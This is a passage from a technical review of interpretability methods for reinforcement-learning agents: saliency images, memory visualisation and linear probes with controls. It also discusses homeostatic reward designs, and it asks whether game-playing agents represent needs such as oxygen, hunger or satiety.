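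Saliency images require an existing screen. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) generated new screens that would make an agent react in a chosen way. They trained a second network on 10,000 frames to compress each screen into a short code and reconstruct it. The training gave extra weight to pixels that influenced the agent and penalised reconstructions that changed its reaction. They could then adjust the code step by step to produce a screen that, for example, maximised the value the agent assigned to "left".

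When they did this for a deep Q-network playing Seaquest, many screens showed low or very low oxygen, whichever action they had chosen to maximise. Going up is the only sensible action then, so they suspected that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. They then watched it play and found that it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions.

The observed deaths are stronger evidence than the generated screens, which can be interpreted in more than one way. If oxygen had no effect on an action's value, changing it would not have helped the procedure meet its objective, and low levels might appear just because they were common in the frames it had learned from. For a second agent, trained with a different algorithm, Rupprecht and colleagues generated screens on which the agent valued one action highly and another very little. These screens also showed low oxygen or nearby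 enemies, and the researchers interpreted low oxygen as a sign of a choice between surviving and suffocating. Low oxygen on a generated screen can therefore suggest either that an agent has learned about the danger or that it has not, depending on which outputs the researchers maximised.

### The memory of a Doom agent

The Seaquest maps and images mostly show how a network reacts to the current screen. A need state should persist after its cues are gone, so an agent's memory is a natural place to look for one. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents a tool that displays the memory of an agent playing Doom. The agent's recurrent state has 128 elements, each between −1 and 1. The tool draws them as a heat map with one row per element and one column per time step, and users can overlay other timelines, including the agent's health.

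In the main task the agent had to find a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order. Picking up an item out of order killed it at once. Three specialists in reinforcement learning, one of whom had designed the agent and the task, explored the recordings. One noticed two elements that changed around the time the agent picked up the health pack and stayed the same until the end of the episode. Another found an element that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until it had collected both the pack and the red armour. The third thought at first that an element recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour, but after looking at other episodes he decided it recorded having seen either armour, and also having picked up the green one.

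None of the specialists reported an element that followed health. The elements they described worked more like records of which items the agent had collected. This is not surprising, because success in the task depended on collecting the items in the right order, and the health pack was the third item. An element that marks the pack as collected persists without an outside cue, but it records progress through the sequence, not a shortage. Jaunet and colleagues present such findings as hypotheses that researchers would have to test by other means.

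The researchers did carry out one crude intervention, on a different agent whose task was to survive by collecting health packs. They set the less active half of its 512 memory elements to zero throughout the game. Over 100 episodes, the agent survived 494 steps on average, compared with 504 with its full memory, and collected about 38 health packs in both cases. At least half of its memory was therefore nearly irrelevant to this task, including any elements in that half that tracked health. The experiment does not show whether any of the remaining elements tracked health.

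### Testing what the pictures suggest

Such interpretations were rarely tested at the time. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency images to make claims about Atari agents. Only three of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence, including Rupprecht and colleagues' suffocation finding. Nikulin and colleagues did not test their claim that attention gathers around the Seaquest oxygen bar as it empties and that the submarine reacts by rising. Zahavy and colleagues also offered no test when they said that their network had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, which they inferred from the submarine shooting at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could refute a claim about misunderstanding.

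In their own experiments, the researchers changed the state of the game and had the game draw the new screen. Blurring or recolouring pixels, by contrast, can produce images that the game would never show, and the network's output on such images may mean little. In Breakout, the saliency of the tunnel through the bricks depended heavily on the tunnel's position. It was high in the original position, which seemed to confirm that the agent aimed at tunnels, but it was not as strong when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, tunnel included.

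In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse to different degrees, often because it died early, while the score's saliency stayed much the same. Changes in saliency and changes in reward were at most weakly correlated, with coefficients from 0.04 to 0.27 when the researchers measured saliency by hiding objects. The score did influence play, but the saliency images could not be used to predict how much a given change would matter. These results come from two games and one type of agent, and neither game has an oxygen supply, but they still undermine the general inference from a region's saliency to how the agent uses it.

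Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has learned to represent, and what behaviour results. For the submarine, the claim might be that the oxygen bar is salient because the network represents a shortage of air, which makes the submarine surface. An experimenter could then vary the oxygen level while keeping the depth, enemies and divers on board the same, and see when the submarine surfaces. This would test how the real oxygen level affects surfacing, but not how it affects other behaviour, such as searching for divers.

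Later researchers kept saliency images but began to score them. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained a network to mark the parts of the screen that an agent needs for its chosen action. They replaced everything else with background and checked whether the agent still chose the same action. In Seaquest it did so 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 44.6 per cent for an older method based on blurring. They also removed marked objects one at a time. In one Seaquest example, the method marked both a shark and the oxygen bar, and the agent stopped firing when they removed the shark. This is direct evidence that the shark mattered to the decision to fire, but it doesn't show what role the bar played. The edits also change the pixels and not the game, so a screen with no oxygen bar may be as unfamiliar to the agent as a blurred one.

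*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach to individual neurons. It looks for the combination of simple concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matches when a neuron is active. In Seaquest, a description might be "oxygen low and diver on board", which would suggest a trigger for surfacing. The paper studies a card game and a moon-landing simulation rather than Seaquest, and examines whether its descriptions are accurate enough for a researcher to change the agent's behaviour in a chosen way. Other researchers choose a quantity first, then train probes to find it in the activations.

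## Decoding game state from an agent's activations

With a map of activations, the viewer has to judge by eye whether the low-oxygen states lie apart from the rest. A probe gives a number that researchers can compare across layers, networks and stages of training. Researchers have mostly probed game-playing agents for positions, flags or objectives, and rarely for anything like oxygen or hunger. Their results are still useful here because they show how a probe can succeed when the agent has learned nothing and fail when the information is probably there.

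### Fitting and testing a linear probe

Suppose an experimenter has recorded the activations of one layer, h, and the true oxygen level, y, on every frame of 100 Seaquest games. A linear probe predicts y as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

ŷ = w·h + b

Here w·h is short for w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, with one weight per activation, so a layer of 512 activations needs 512 weights. The experimenter uses 75 of the games to find the w and b that minimise the squared errors. Some activations may stay at zero for a whole game and others may rise and fall together, and then very different weights fit almost equally well. Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights.

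The experimenter then tests the probe on the other 25 games. It is important to hold back whole games, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a probe that had one of them in its training data could get the other right by remembering it. The usual score is the share of the variance that the probe explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

In this formula ȳ is the average true level. If the true levels on three frames are 20, 40 and 60 and the probe predicts 25, 40 and 55, the squared errors add up to 50 and the squared distances from the average add up to 800, so R² is about 0.94. A probe that predicted the average every time would score 0.

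Some probes predict a category, such as "low" or "not low". If oxygen is low on a tenth of the frames, a probe that always answers "not low" is right 90 per cent of the time. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over the most common answer a probe achieves:

recovery = (accuracy − accuracy of the most common answer) / (1 − accuracy of the most common answer)

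An oxygen probe with 95 per cent accuracy would then have a recovery of only 0.5.

### Controls

A high score on new games does not show where the information came from. One control is to fit the same probe to the raw observations. If the probe explains 99 per cent of the variance in oxygen when fitted to the pixels and 94 per cent when fitted to the network's last layer, the network has passed on most of the information about oxygen that was already on the screen.

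This control is harder to interpret when the probe predicts something about the future. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) reports that trained teams of two simulated humanoids played better when they were better at predicting what opponents and teammates would do. Each player's inputs include the ball's position and velocity, but not where it will be in two seconds. A probe could often work that out from the inputs, since a rolling ball mostly keeps rolling. A probe on the player's internal state therefore has to be more accurate than a probe on the observations, preferably one that also gets the last few seconds of them. Otherwise the probe may be making the prediction instead of the player.

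An untrained network is a second useful comparison, because a network with random weights still carries information about its input. Each activation is an arbitrary mixture of pixels, and with enough mixtures a probe can often recover the length of a bar. A random recurrent network also retains traces of its recent inputs. Training has made the oxygen level easier to read only if a probe decodes it more accurately from the trained network than from the untrained one.

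To check the probe, the experimenter can train it on recorded oxygen levels shuffled randomly across frames. The probe should then do no better than chance on new games. A higher score points to a mistake, such as the same frames appearing in both the training and test sets. But a simple shuffle does not show whether the probe is flexible enough to learn the task by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a stricter test using the language model ELMo. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has one random tag wherever it appears. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task. A probe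 with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Because the larger probe could memorise random tags so well, its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence of what ELMo had learned. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6 per cent and hardly affected the real one.

An equivalent for Seaquest would assign each position of the submarine its own random oxygen level. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to such tasks because random tags can produce a fairly trivial problem that does not look like natural language and that a pure memoriser solves best. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the probe and the activations together can describe the labels, which penalises memorising without needing a separate control task.

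A newer variation suits an oxygen probe better. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which saved activations from a language model's reasoning will work when the experimenters insert them elsewhere. Early activations work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early an activation came. The control shuffles the true labels only among activations from the same position, and probes trained on the unshuffled labels still score clearly better. In Seaquest, the submarine's depth could confound an oxygen probe in the same way if the agent tends to be deep when its oxygen is low. Shuffling oxygen levels only among frames at the same depth would show how well a probe could score from depth alone.

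Finally, the experimenter can test the probe in environments other than those it was trained on. If an oxygen probe is actually responding to a particular arrangement of sharks, it should fail on a level where the sharks are arranged differently. But a probe that works on new levels may still depend on something the levels share, such as the oxygen bar.

### Flags, towers and Atari memory, 2018 to 2019

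The best-known early results come from agents that have long been superseded. In 2018, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind published *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained an agent to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. The agent learned from first-person pixels and game points on randomly generated maps. The researchers took 200 yes-or-no facts from the game engine, such as whether the agent had the flag, whether it had recently seen its teammate and whether it would soon be in the opponents' base, and tried to predict each one from the agent's internal state with logistic regression, a linear probe for yes-or-no questions.

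The probe detected whether both flags were away from their bases with an AUC of 91 per cent. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random moment when this is true than to one when it is false, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The figure was 70 per cent for an agent trained by simpler self-play. A first-person view rarely shows both flags at once, so the agent probably had to combine what it had seen at different times.

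One neuron was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 training games this information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it. Flag possession is a little like an inventory, so this is good evidence that reward alone can train an agent to represent very clearly who has what. It is not evidence that the agent represents a shortage and tries to correct it. The neuron might have had no effect on behaviour, or it might have controlled whether the agent escorted its teammate, which agents learned to do and then stopped doing midway through training.

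OpenAI's agent for Dota 2 posed a harder problem. In this game two teams of five characters try to invade each other's base, and a game lasts about 40 minutes. OpenAI Five, as the company called its system, has a recurrent network for each character. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, asked whether the recurrent state contained plans. They trained decoders to predict future events, such as the destruction of a tower, using a target that grows as the event approaches:

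yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ), with γ = 1 − 1/900

Here xₜ is 1 when the event is about to happen and 0 otherwise. At roughly 7.5 steps per second, the target is about 0.6 when a tower will fall in one minute and close to 0 when none will fall for a long time. Other decoders predicted the chance of winning, the character's wealth compared with its teammates', and its next kill or death.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the system played against itself. They report evidence that the system plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best with version 10,000 of the network, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving up to version 56,000. In one episode, a character's predicted risk of death rose as attackers closed in and fell as it escaped.

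A death prediction that rises in danger and falls in safety somewhat resembles fear, but the decoder may have done some of the predicting itself. The decoders were networks with hidden layers, which Hewitt and Liang found to have a large capacity for learning a task on their own. Some events are also easy to predict from the visible game, such as an attack on a tower when five characters are walking towards it. Raiman and colleagues give no results for decoders trained on the agent's observations, so the recurrent state may contain only a good summary of the present, from which the decoder works out the likely future. The improvement over training suggests, however, that the agent's learning contributed something.

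*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) made it much easier to probe Atari agents for resource levels. An Atari game keeps its state in 128 bytes of memory, and the researchers used commented source code to find out what many of them mean in 22 games. Seaquest has 18 labels, four of them in a category for scores, clocks, lives and other displays. The paper gives Seaquest's oxygen meter as an example of a display, so the labels include at least one real resource level. The published scores are averages, so they do not show how well any probe predicted oxygen.

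The benchmark was mainly for comparing ways of learning from images without reward, but in an appendix Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained on reward with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each linear probe had to predict the right value from the 256 a byte can take. The scores below are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine how often the probe is right when it predicts a value with how often it finds that value when it occurs.

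| Game | Most common value | Untrained network | Trained agent | Agent's average game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,620 |
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 580 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 21 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Tennis | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | −4.3 |
| Mean of 22 games | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | |

In Seaquest, a probe predicted the game's state from the trained network's activations better than always guessing the most common value would, but it did better still with an untrained, random network. The same happened in most of the other games, so training seems to have removed information that a random network preserves. The obvious explanation for Montezuma's Revenge is that the agent never scored a point and so had nothing to learn from. That cannot explain the result in Pong, where the agent won every point.

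The Pong agent must have used the ball's position, but it may have needed only a rough idea of whether the ball was above or below its paddle. A probe scored on predicting the exact value out of 256 gets no credit for that rough information. The same would be true for an agent that distinguished low oxygen from high oxygen but not 40 units from 41. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they need thorough investigation with other agents, but they are still a good reason to require an untrained network as a control, particularly when probing for anything the game displays.

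Later work found a looser link between how well game state can be read from a network and how well an agent built on that network plays. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared several pretrained networks on Seaquest and three other games. The networks' scores on Anand and colleagues' labels had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the agents' performance, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Their scores for predicting reward had a correlation of 0.78. A network can evidently be useful to an agent without preserving every variable in the game's memory, as long as it preserves those that affect reward.

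### Probing for a self in NetHack rooms

More recently, in *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) probed an agent's activations for its position. They start from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory, in which a basic form of consciousness depends on a model of the self, rooted in the body's condition, and a model of the world. They suggest that changes in hit points or resources could play the part of emotions in a computer game, but they did not probe for these.

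Their agents crossed a room of 15 by 15 squares in the game NetHack to reach a staircase. Some versions of the room contained monsters, or hidden traps that moved the agent to a random square. The researchers recorded 230,000 steps per agent and trained probes to predict its column and row separately. In one experiment, the agent had a recurrent state and saw only the 5 by 5 squares around it. The researchers excluded positions near the walls so that the current view could not reveal the agent's location. Random guessing would have been right 9.1 per cent of the time. Linear probes were right 25.6 per cent of the time in the empty room, 58.5 per cent with monsters, 40.6 per cent with traps, and 25.1 per cent in an unlit room with both monsters and traps.

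Leaving out the walls is a good alternative to a probe on raw observations because it removes the answer from the observation, so the agent's memory must have contributed something. The comparison with random guessing is weak, however. If an agent spends much of its time in a few columns, those columns are easy to guess, and even an untrained recurrent network might retain a trace of a wall it passed three steps ago. Immertreu and colleagues treat their results as support for a world model, but without stronger comparisons, a simpler memory of recent views could also explain them.

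Another of their results suggests that a probe can miss information that is present. Agents without memory received the entire map, with their own position marked. In the room with traps, probes on the layers closest to this input identified the position less than 9 per cent of the time, barely above the 6.7 per cent expected from random guessing. The position was almost certainly still present after a single layer of processing. The probes probably could not extract it from more than 26,000 activations, and the researchers mention that longer training might improve them.

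These results don't show whether an agent represents its own condition. An agent has to track its position, but position isn't a resource that can run low. The researchers had removed the part of the network that processes NetHack's status line, where the game displays hit points, and they leave the study of internal state variables to future work.

### Foraging without a readable position

In ForageWorld, by contrast, the agent has plenty of needs. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built this environment as a grid of 96 by 96 squares with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. The agent sees a window of 9 by 11 squares and has a recurrent state of 512 activations. It also receives its health, food, drink and energy as inputs. Its reward at each step depends on whether each of these levels is above or below 5:

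reward = 0.1 × (1 + s(health) + s(food) + s(drink) + s(energy))

The value s is 1 above the threshold and −1 below it. An agent with everything above 5 gets 0.5 per step, and one short only of food gets 0.3. Food level was among the best predictors of when agents switched between short-, medium- and long-range movement. This is consistent with hunger affecting where agents go, but it could also arise because food runs down on long journeys.

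The study decoded the agent's position, not food. Ridge regression on the recurrent state predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than a baseline based on its average speed. It also beat the baseline at predicting positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. The researchers trained each decoder on the first 75 per cent of the steps in an episode and tested it on the rest, so it could not rely on neighbouring steps being alike. A single decoder also worked across many arenas with different layouts.

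However, these agents were also trained to predict their own position, through an additional output whose error formed part of the training loss. When the researchers removed this auxiliary loss, decoding fell to chance, so reward alone had not produced a representation of position that a linear decoder could read. Yet the agents' movement patterns looked much the same, and performance suffered only in large arenas. Removing 90 per cent of the network's connections made position easier to decode and left performance about the same.

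Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the agents could not learn to encode position from reward alone, and that this explains their worse performance in large arenas. That may be right, but the evidence is also consistent with the agents encoding position in a form that a linear decoder misses, or encoding something more useful, such as the way back to the last lake. The auxiliary loss trained the network to make its position easy for a small output layer to read, so it is unsurprising that another simple decoder could read it too. A probe's success at decoding hunger would be just as unsurprising in any agent trained to report its hunger.

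The researchers logged food, drink, energy and health at every step, along with the recurrent state, but the appendix reports no attempt to decode the four levels from that state. Decoding them would not reveal much, since the agent receives all four as inputs. The logs also contain timers that count towards the loss of the next point of food, drink or energy, which the description of the agent's inputs does not mention. If a probe predicted the hunger timer better from the recurrent state than from the current inputs, it would show that the agent keeps track of its hunger between visible changes, making it more like the agents with hidden hunger.

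### Hidden automata

Allchin's preprint has the cleanest measurements of how closely reward is related to how well the state can be decoded. The tasks are automata, simple machines that move between a few states as symbols arrive. In the parity task, the symbols are 0s and 1s, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability one half; otherwise the environment picks it at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, so it can work out the state only by remembering the relevant information about past symbols. It gets a reward of 1 if the number of 1s is even at the end.

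Because the automaton is known, Allchin can calculate the best possible success rate by working backwards from the last step:

V(q, r) = ½ × (best V after any symbol) + ½ × (average V over all symbols)

V(q, r) is the probability of success from state q with r steps left. In the parity task, an agent that controls the last step and knows the state can always make the count even, while a random last symbol succeeds half the time. The best success rate is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, so an agent can reach 0.67 of the best rate without having learned anything. An agent trained with a weak algorithm reached 0.66, and the probe for the state was at chance.

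The main test used 153 new automata with three to seven states. In 103 of them, which Allchin calls permutation automata, no symbol sends two states to the same next state. Parity is one, because a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them unchanged, so every past symbol continues to matter. In the other 50, some symbol can merge two states, after which it no longer matters which of them the machine was in. Allchin trained recurrent agents with PPO, five times per automaton, and counted the state as decodable if the average recovery was at least 0.5. Reward counted as high if it was at least 0.85 of the best possible rate.

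| Outcome | Permutation automata | Other automata |
|---|---|---|
| State not decodable | 86 | 20 |
| State decodable, low reward | 8 | 13 |
| State decodable, high reward | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 103 | 50 |

The agents' networks were large enough in every case, since the same type of network learned to predict the state when Allchin trained it to do so directly. A probe with a hidden layer found the state in only three of the 106 failures, so most of them probably weren't caused by an encoding that a simpler probe couldn't read. Allchin suggests that the reward gives the agents too little guidance. In the parity task, a single later random symbol makes an even or odd result equally likely, whatever the agent did before it.

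Of the 28 agents that reached high reward, 26 had a decodable state. The other two were among the 106 agents whose state was not decodable. This is stronger evidence than the Atari results that decodability and reward are linked, but Allchin selected tasks in which knowing the state greatly raises the best possible score. Knowing the oxygen level in Seaquest may not matter as much, because agents can collect thousands of points before they suffocate.

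In the other direction the link is much weaker. Among the 47 automata with a decodable state, 21 had low reward. In one of Allchin's hand-designed tasks, where the agent had to finish with the sequence 1000, the probe beat the most common answer by 62 percentage points, yet the agent achieved only 0.41 of the best success rate. Such an agent resembles the Seaquest network that responded to an empty oxygen bar and never surfaced. (The state is not always idle in such cases. In a similar task, changing it inside the network affected actions in some training runs and not in others.)

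The distinction between the automata suggests which resource levels an agent should find easy to track, although Allchin did not study resource levels. A full refill makes the earlier history irrelevant, because a submarine with a full tank has the same oxygen whether or not it nearly ran out before. Hunger that drops to zero after a meal works the same way. In these cases, the agent may only need to remember how long ago the last refill was. A running count of keys that the agent picks up and uses is harder to track, because one forgotten key makes every later count wrong. Even so, being able to merge states does not guarantee success, since 20 of the 50 automata that could do so also failed.

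Additional observations can help. In a counting task with five states, Allchin showed agents an extra symbol that revealed the true state a tenth of the time and was random otherwise. The agents then reached 0.90 of the best success rate, and the probe beat always guessing the most common answer by 38 percentage points. Also training the agents to predict the extra symbol raised these figures only to 0.93 and 47. On sequences much longer than those in training, however, this added training raised performance from 0.61 to 0.80. A more decodable state may therefore matter mainly in unfamiliar situations, which is where a need state should differ from a collection of habits.

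### How much a probe's score can settle

Suppose a probe predicts oxygen from an agent's activations better than probes trained on the raw screen, on an untrained network's activations or with shuffled labels, and it still works in new environments. The agent has then probably learned to track its oxygen or something that closely follows it. It passes the tracking test, as the hypothetical agent A did, but these results don't show whether the representation has a causal effect on its behaviour.

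A failed probe is harder to interpret. Suppose two activations, a and c, each take the values 1 and −1, and oxygen is low whenever they have the same sign. The product a × c is then 1 when oxygen is low and −1 otherwise, but no weighted sum of a and c can separate the two cases, so a linear probe on them fails. A later layer of the network could still combine them and act on the result. A probe of the recurrent state may also fail if the agent always sees its oxygen bar, because it can read the level again on the next frame instead of storing it.

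The experimenter may also be probing for the wrong quantity. A submarine with 50 units of oxygen is safe just below the surface but may run out before it can surface from the bottom of the screen. Its safety depends on the margin, which is the oxygen left minus the oxygen needed to get back up. An agent with a real urge for air might track this margin closely and the oxygen level only loosely. A probe for the level would then score only moderately well, even though this is the kind of agent the experimenter wants to find. It therefore makes sense to probe for both quantities and to use frames where one is high and the other is low.

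## Agents trained to keep themselves supplied

Some researchers train agents whose only task is to stay alive or to keep several resources at a healthy level. Of all agents trained by reinforcement learning, these should be the most likely to develop need states, because almost everything they do affects how soon they run short of something. However, the designers have usually built in part of the need themselves, and a probe may find only that part.

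### The drive function

A common design is homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which reward depends on keeping bodily variables near target values. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, based it on a mathematical version of Hull's drive. They describe the body by a list of variables H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as blood glucose and temperature, and give each variable a target, h*ᵢ. The drive measures how far the whole body is from its targets:

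D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive grows with a shortage. If food is the only variable and has a target of 100, setting n to 4 and m to 2 makes the drive the square of the shortage. Moving from 60 to 80 then reduces the drive from 1,600 to 400 and earns a reward of 1,200, while moving from 90 to 100 earns 100. That is 60 per unit of food for the hungry agent and 10 per unit for the nearly full one. Keramati and Gutkin show that food is worth more to a hungrier agent whenever n > m > 1.

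The same exponents make needs interfere with each other. Suppose the agent is also 40 units short of water. Eating enough to raise food from 60 to 80 now lowers its drive from about 2,263 to 1,649. The reward is about 613, roughly half what it would be without the water shortage. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this effect because they think a theory of drive should explain how an unrelated need weakens a reward.

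The formula also repairs Hull's difficulty with animals that eat before they lack anything. If γ is the discount factor, the rewards over an agent's life add up to:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) × (D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + …)

The agent cannot change its starting drive, D(H₀), so it maximises reward by keeping its future drives low, with the nearest ones counting most. Preventing a shortage is therefore as worthwhile as correcting one. (With γ equal to 1, the rewards would add up to the first drive minus the last, and an agent that nearly starved along the way would earn as much as one that ate regularly.)

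An agent can learn to prevent a shortage without having a need state. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a cue. Over several days, the animals began to counteract the cooling as soon as the cue appeared, and the simulated agent learned to do the same. When the real animals got the cue without the alcohol, the response pushed their temperature above normal, away from the target. A learned link between cue and response is enough to explain this. The reward reinforces any mechanism that keeps the variable near its target, including a response triggered by a cue.

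In this kind of training, the designer chooses the variables, their targets and how much a shortage matters, and a program outside the network calculates the drive. The designer often supplies the levels as inputs too, as in Simmons-Edler and colleagues' ForageWorld. Laurencon and colleagues give their agent each variable's deviation from its target, reasoning that an animal may have a hunger signal without knowing its exact or ideal reserves. A probe that finds the shortage in such a network has therefore found one of the network's inputs.

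Finding that a network had computed the drive itself would be more informative, because the network does not strictly need it; only the training program uses D. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* raises the same problem for animals, where it is unclear whether certain neural signals represent the body's state or the drive. The formula suggests a way to tell the two apart. In the example with food alone, the drive falls three times as far when the level rises from 60 to 80 as when it rises by the same amount from 80 to 100. An activation that follows the drive should show the same difference, and it should also respond to a shortage of water.

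### Four needs in one agent

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) used this reward, with the same exponents, for agents with four needs at once. Each of four resources is concentrated in a different part of a grid. The agent sees the resource amounts in the 3 by 3 block of squares around it and its own four levels. These levels start at 0.5, have a target of 5 and fall by 0.004 per step. If the agent stays in one place, one level rises while the others fall.

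The researchers compared two designs with the same number of weights. One was a single deep Q-network that learned from the combined reward. The other was a modular agent with four smaller networks, each learning from the reward for one level only. The modular agent summed the four networks' estimates for each action and took the action with the highest total. It reached stable levels sooner and needed almost no random exploration, perhaps because each network led the agent to places it would not have visited under the others.

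Halfway through the 30,000 steps, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth level at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. The researchers interpret this as the modular agent being more robust to an unfamiliar situation.

The drive formula may be another cause. An excess of 15 adds 15⁴, or 50,625, to the sum under the root. Before the change, raising one of the other levels from 2 below its target to 1 below gave a reward of 3 if the rest were on target. Afterwards it gave about 0.03. The single network was still learning, so it may have neglected its other needs because meeting them now brought almost no reward. The separate networks' rewards for the other three levels did not change. But each of these networks also received the excessive level as an input,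 and may have learned to ignore levels that did not affect its own reward.

The modular agent has separate needs because the researchers designed it that way. They did not examine either agent's activations, so the experiment does not show whether a single network would develop distinct internal variables for its needs.

### Satiety in the Doom foragers

The Doom agents of Sokoloski and colleagues are a better place to look for a need that training produced, because half of the designs did not receive their satiety as an input. The agents' reward equals their satiety, so an increase from 60 to 80 adds as much reward per frame as an increase from 80 to 100. Any extra urgency at low levels therefore has to come from the risk of dying.

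The agents saw the field through a window of 160 by 120 pixels. The field contained five kinds of food and five kinds of poison. The researchers made the task harder by changing what these objects looked like. In the easiest version, all food looked like a red apple and all poison like a blue one. Other versions used striped patches, handwritten digits or photographs from a standard image collection.

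They trained each combination of memory and satiety input three times, usually for eight billion frames. An agent that did nothing survived for 200 frames. Agents with either memory or the satiety input lived considerably longer than agents with neither, and agents with both lived longest in every version. The satiety input did not make the agents noticeably better at telling food from poison, so it must have helped them in some other way.

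To find out what the networks represented, the researchers tried to predict the value estimate on 100,000 frames from two quantities, current satiety and the time until the next meal. In agents with the satiety input, satiety predicted the estimate very well. In agents with neither memory nor that input, the time until the next meal predicted it well, presumably because the agent could see the food it was about to reach.

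Satiety also predicted the value estimate in the recurrent agents without the input. That estimate is a weighted sum of the output layer's activations (normally 128), so the activations must contain information about satiety. The agents can only have got that information from memory, so the result meets the tracking test.

Knowing its satiety should help an agent avoid wasting food. Suppose an agent with a satiety of 90 reaches food worth 40 points. If it eats at once, its satiety stops at 100 and 30 points are wasted. If it waits until its satiety falls to 60, it wastes nothing. Waiting matters because food becomes scarcer relative to poison as the agent eats it. Only the agents with the satiety input waited like this. They stood still more than twice as often as agents without it and moved backwards more often. Among the agents without the input, the recurrent ones wasted more food than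 those with no memory.

These agents tracked satiety but didn't use it for the behaviour it would most obviously have helped. This is possible because the value estimate and the action probabilities depend on differently weighted sums of the same output activations, so a combination of activations can raise the value estimate without affecting whether the agent moves forward. The dueling network that responded to an empty oxygen bar but never surfaced could also change its value estimate without changing its actions.

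But an estimate of satiety too rough for timing meals might still be good enough to make a starving agent hurry or take food near poison. Sokoloski and colleagues do not report whether recurrent agents without the input behaved differently when close to death, so these agents could still have a hunger that affects behaviour only when satiety is low.

The study also did not change satiety inside any network or give an agent a false satiety reading. The effect of a false reading is fairly predictable in the memoryless agents that receive satiety as an input. That input is their only source of information about their satiety, so if they wait only when satiety is high, the input must be causing the wait. In the recurrent agents without this input, an experimenter would first have to find the internal estimate of satiety, and the study looked for satiety only through the value estimate. It did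 not train a probe on the output activations or test the agents with a new kind of food while they were hungry.

### Hunger and energy that affect what the agent does

Hidden hunger had a clearer influence in Cho and colleagues' digit-image world. After the first step, the agent's past can affect its choice of action only through the two numbers from the recurrent part. These numbers follow true hunger and sickness so closely that they can contain little other information.

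The agent must also weigh hunger against sickness. Rotten food removes hunger as completely as fresh prey does, but it raises sickness by 0.25 instead of 0.05. Running away from a predator adds 0.1 to sickness, while staying put lowers it by 0.05. In an appendix, Cho and colleagues compare what the agents did with the same kind of object at different levels, counting hunger as high above 0.8 and low below 0.4. The agent that had to remember its condition and the agent that received the levels as inputs both changed their choices with the levels. The agent with no access to the levels behaved almost the same throughout.

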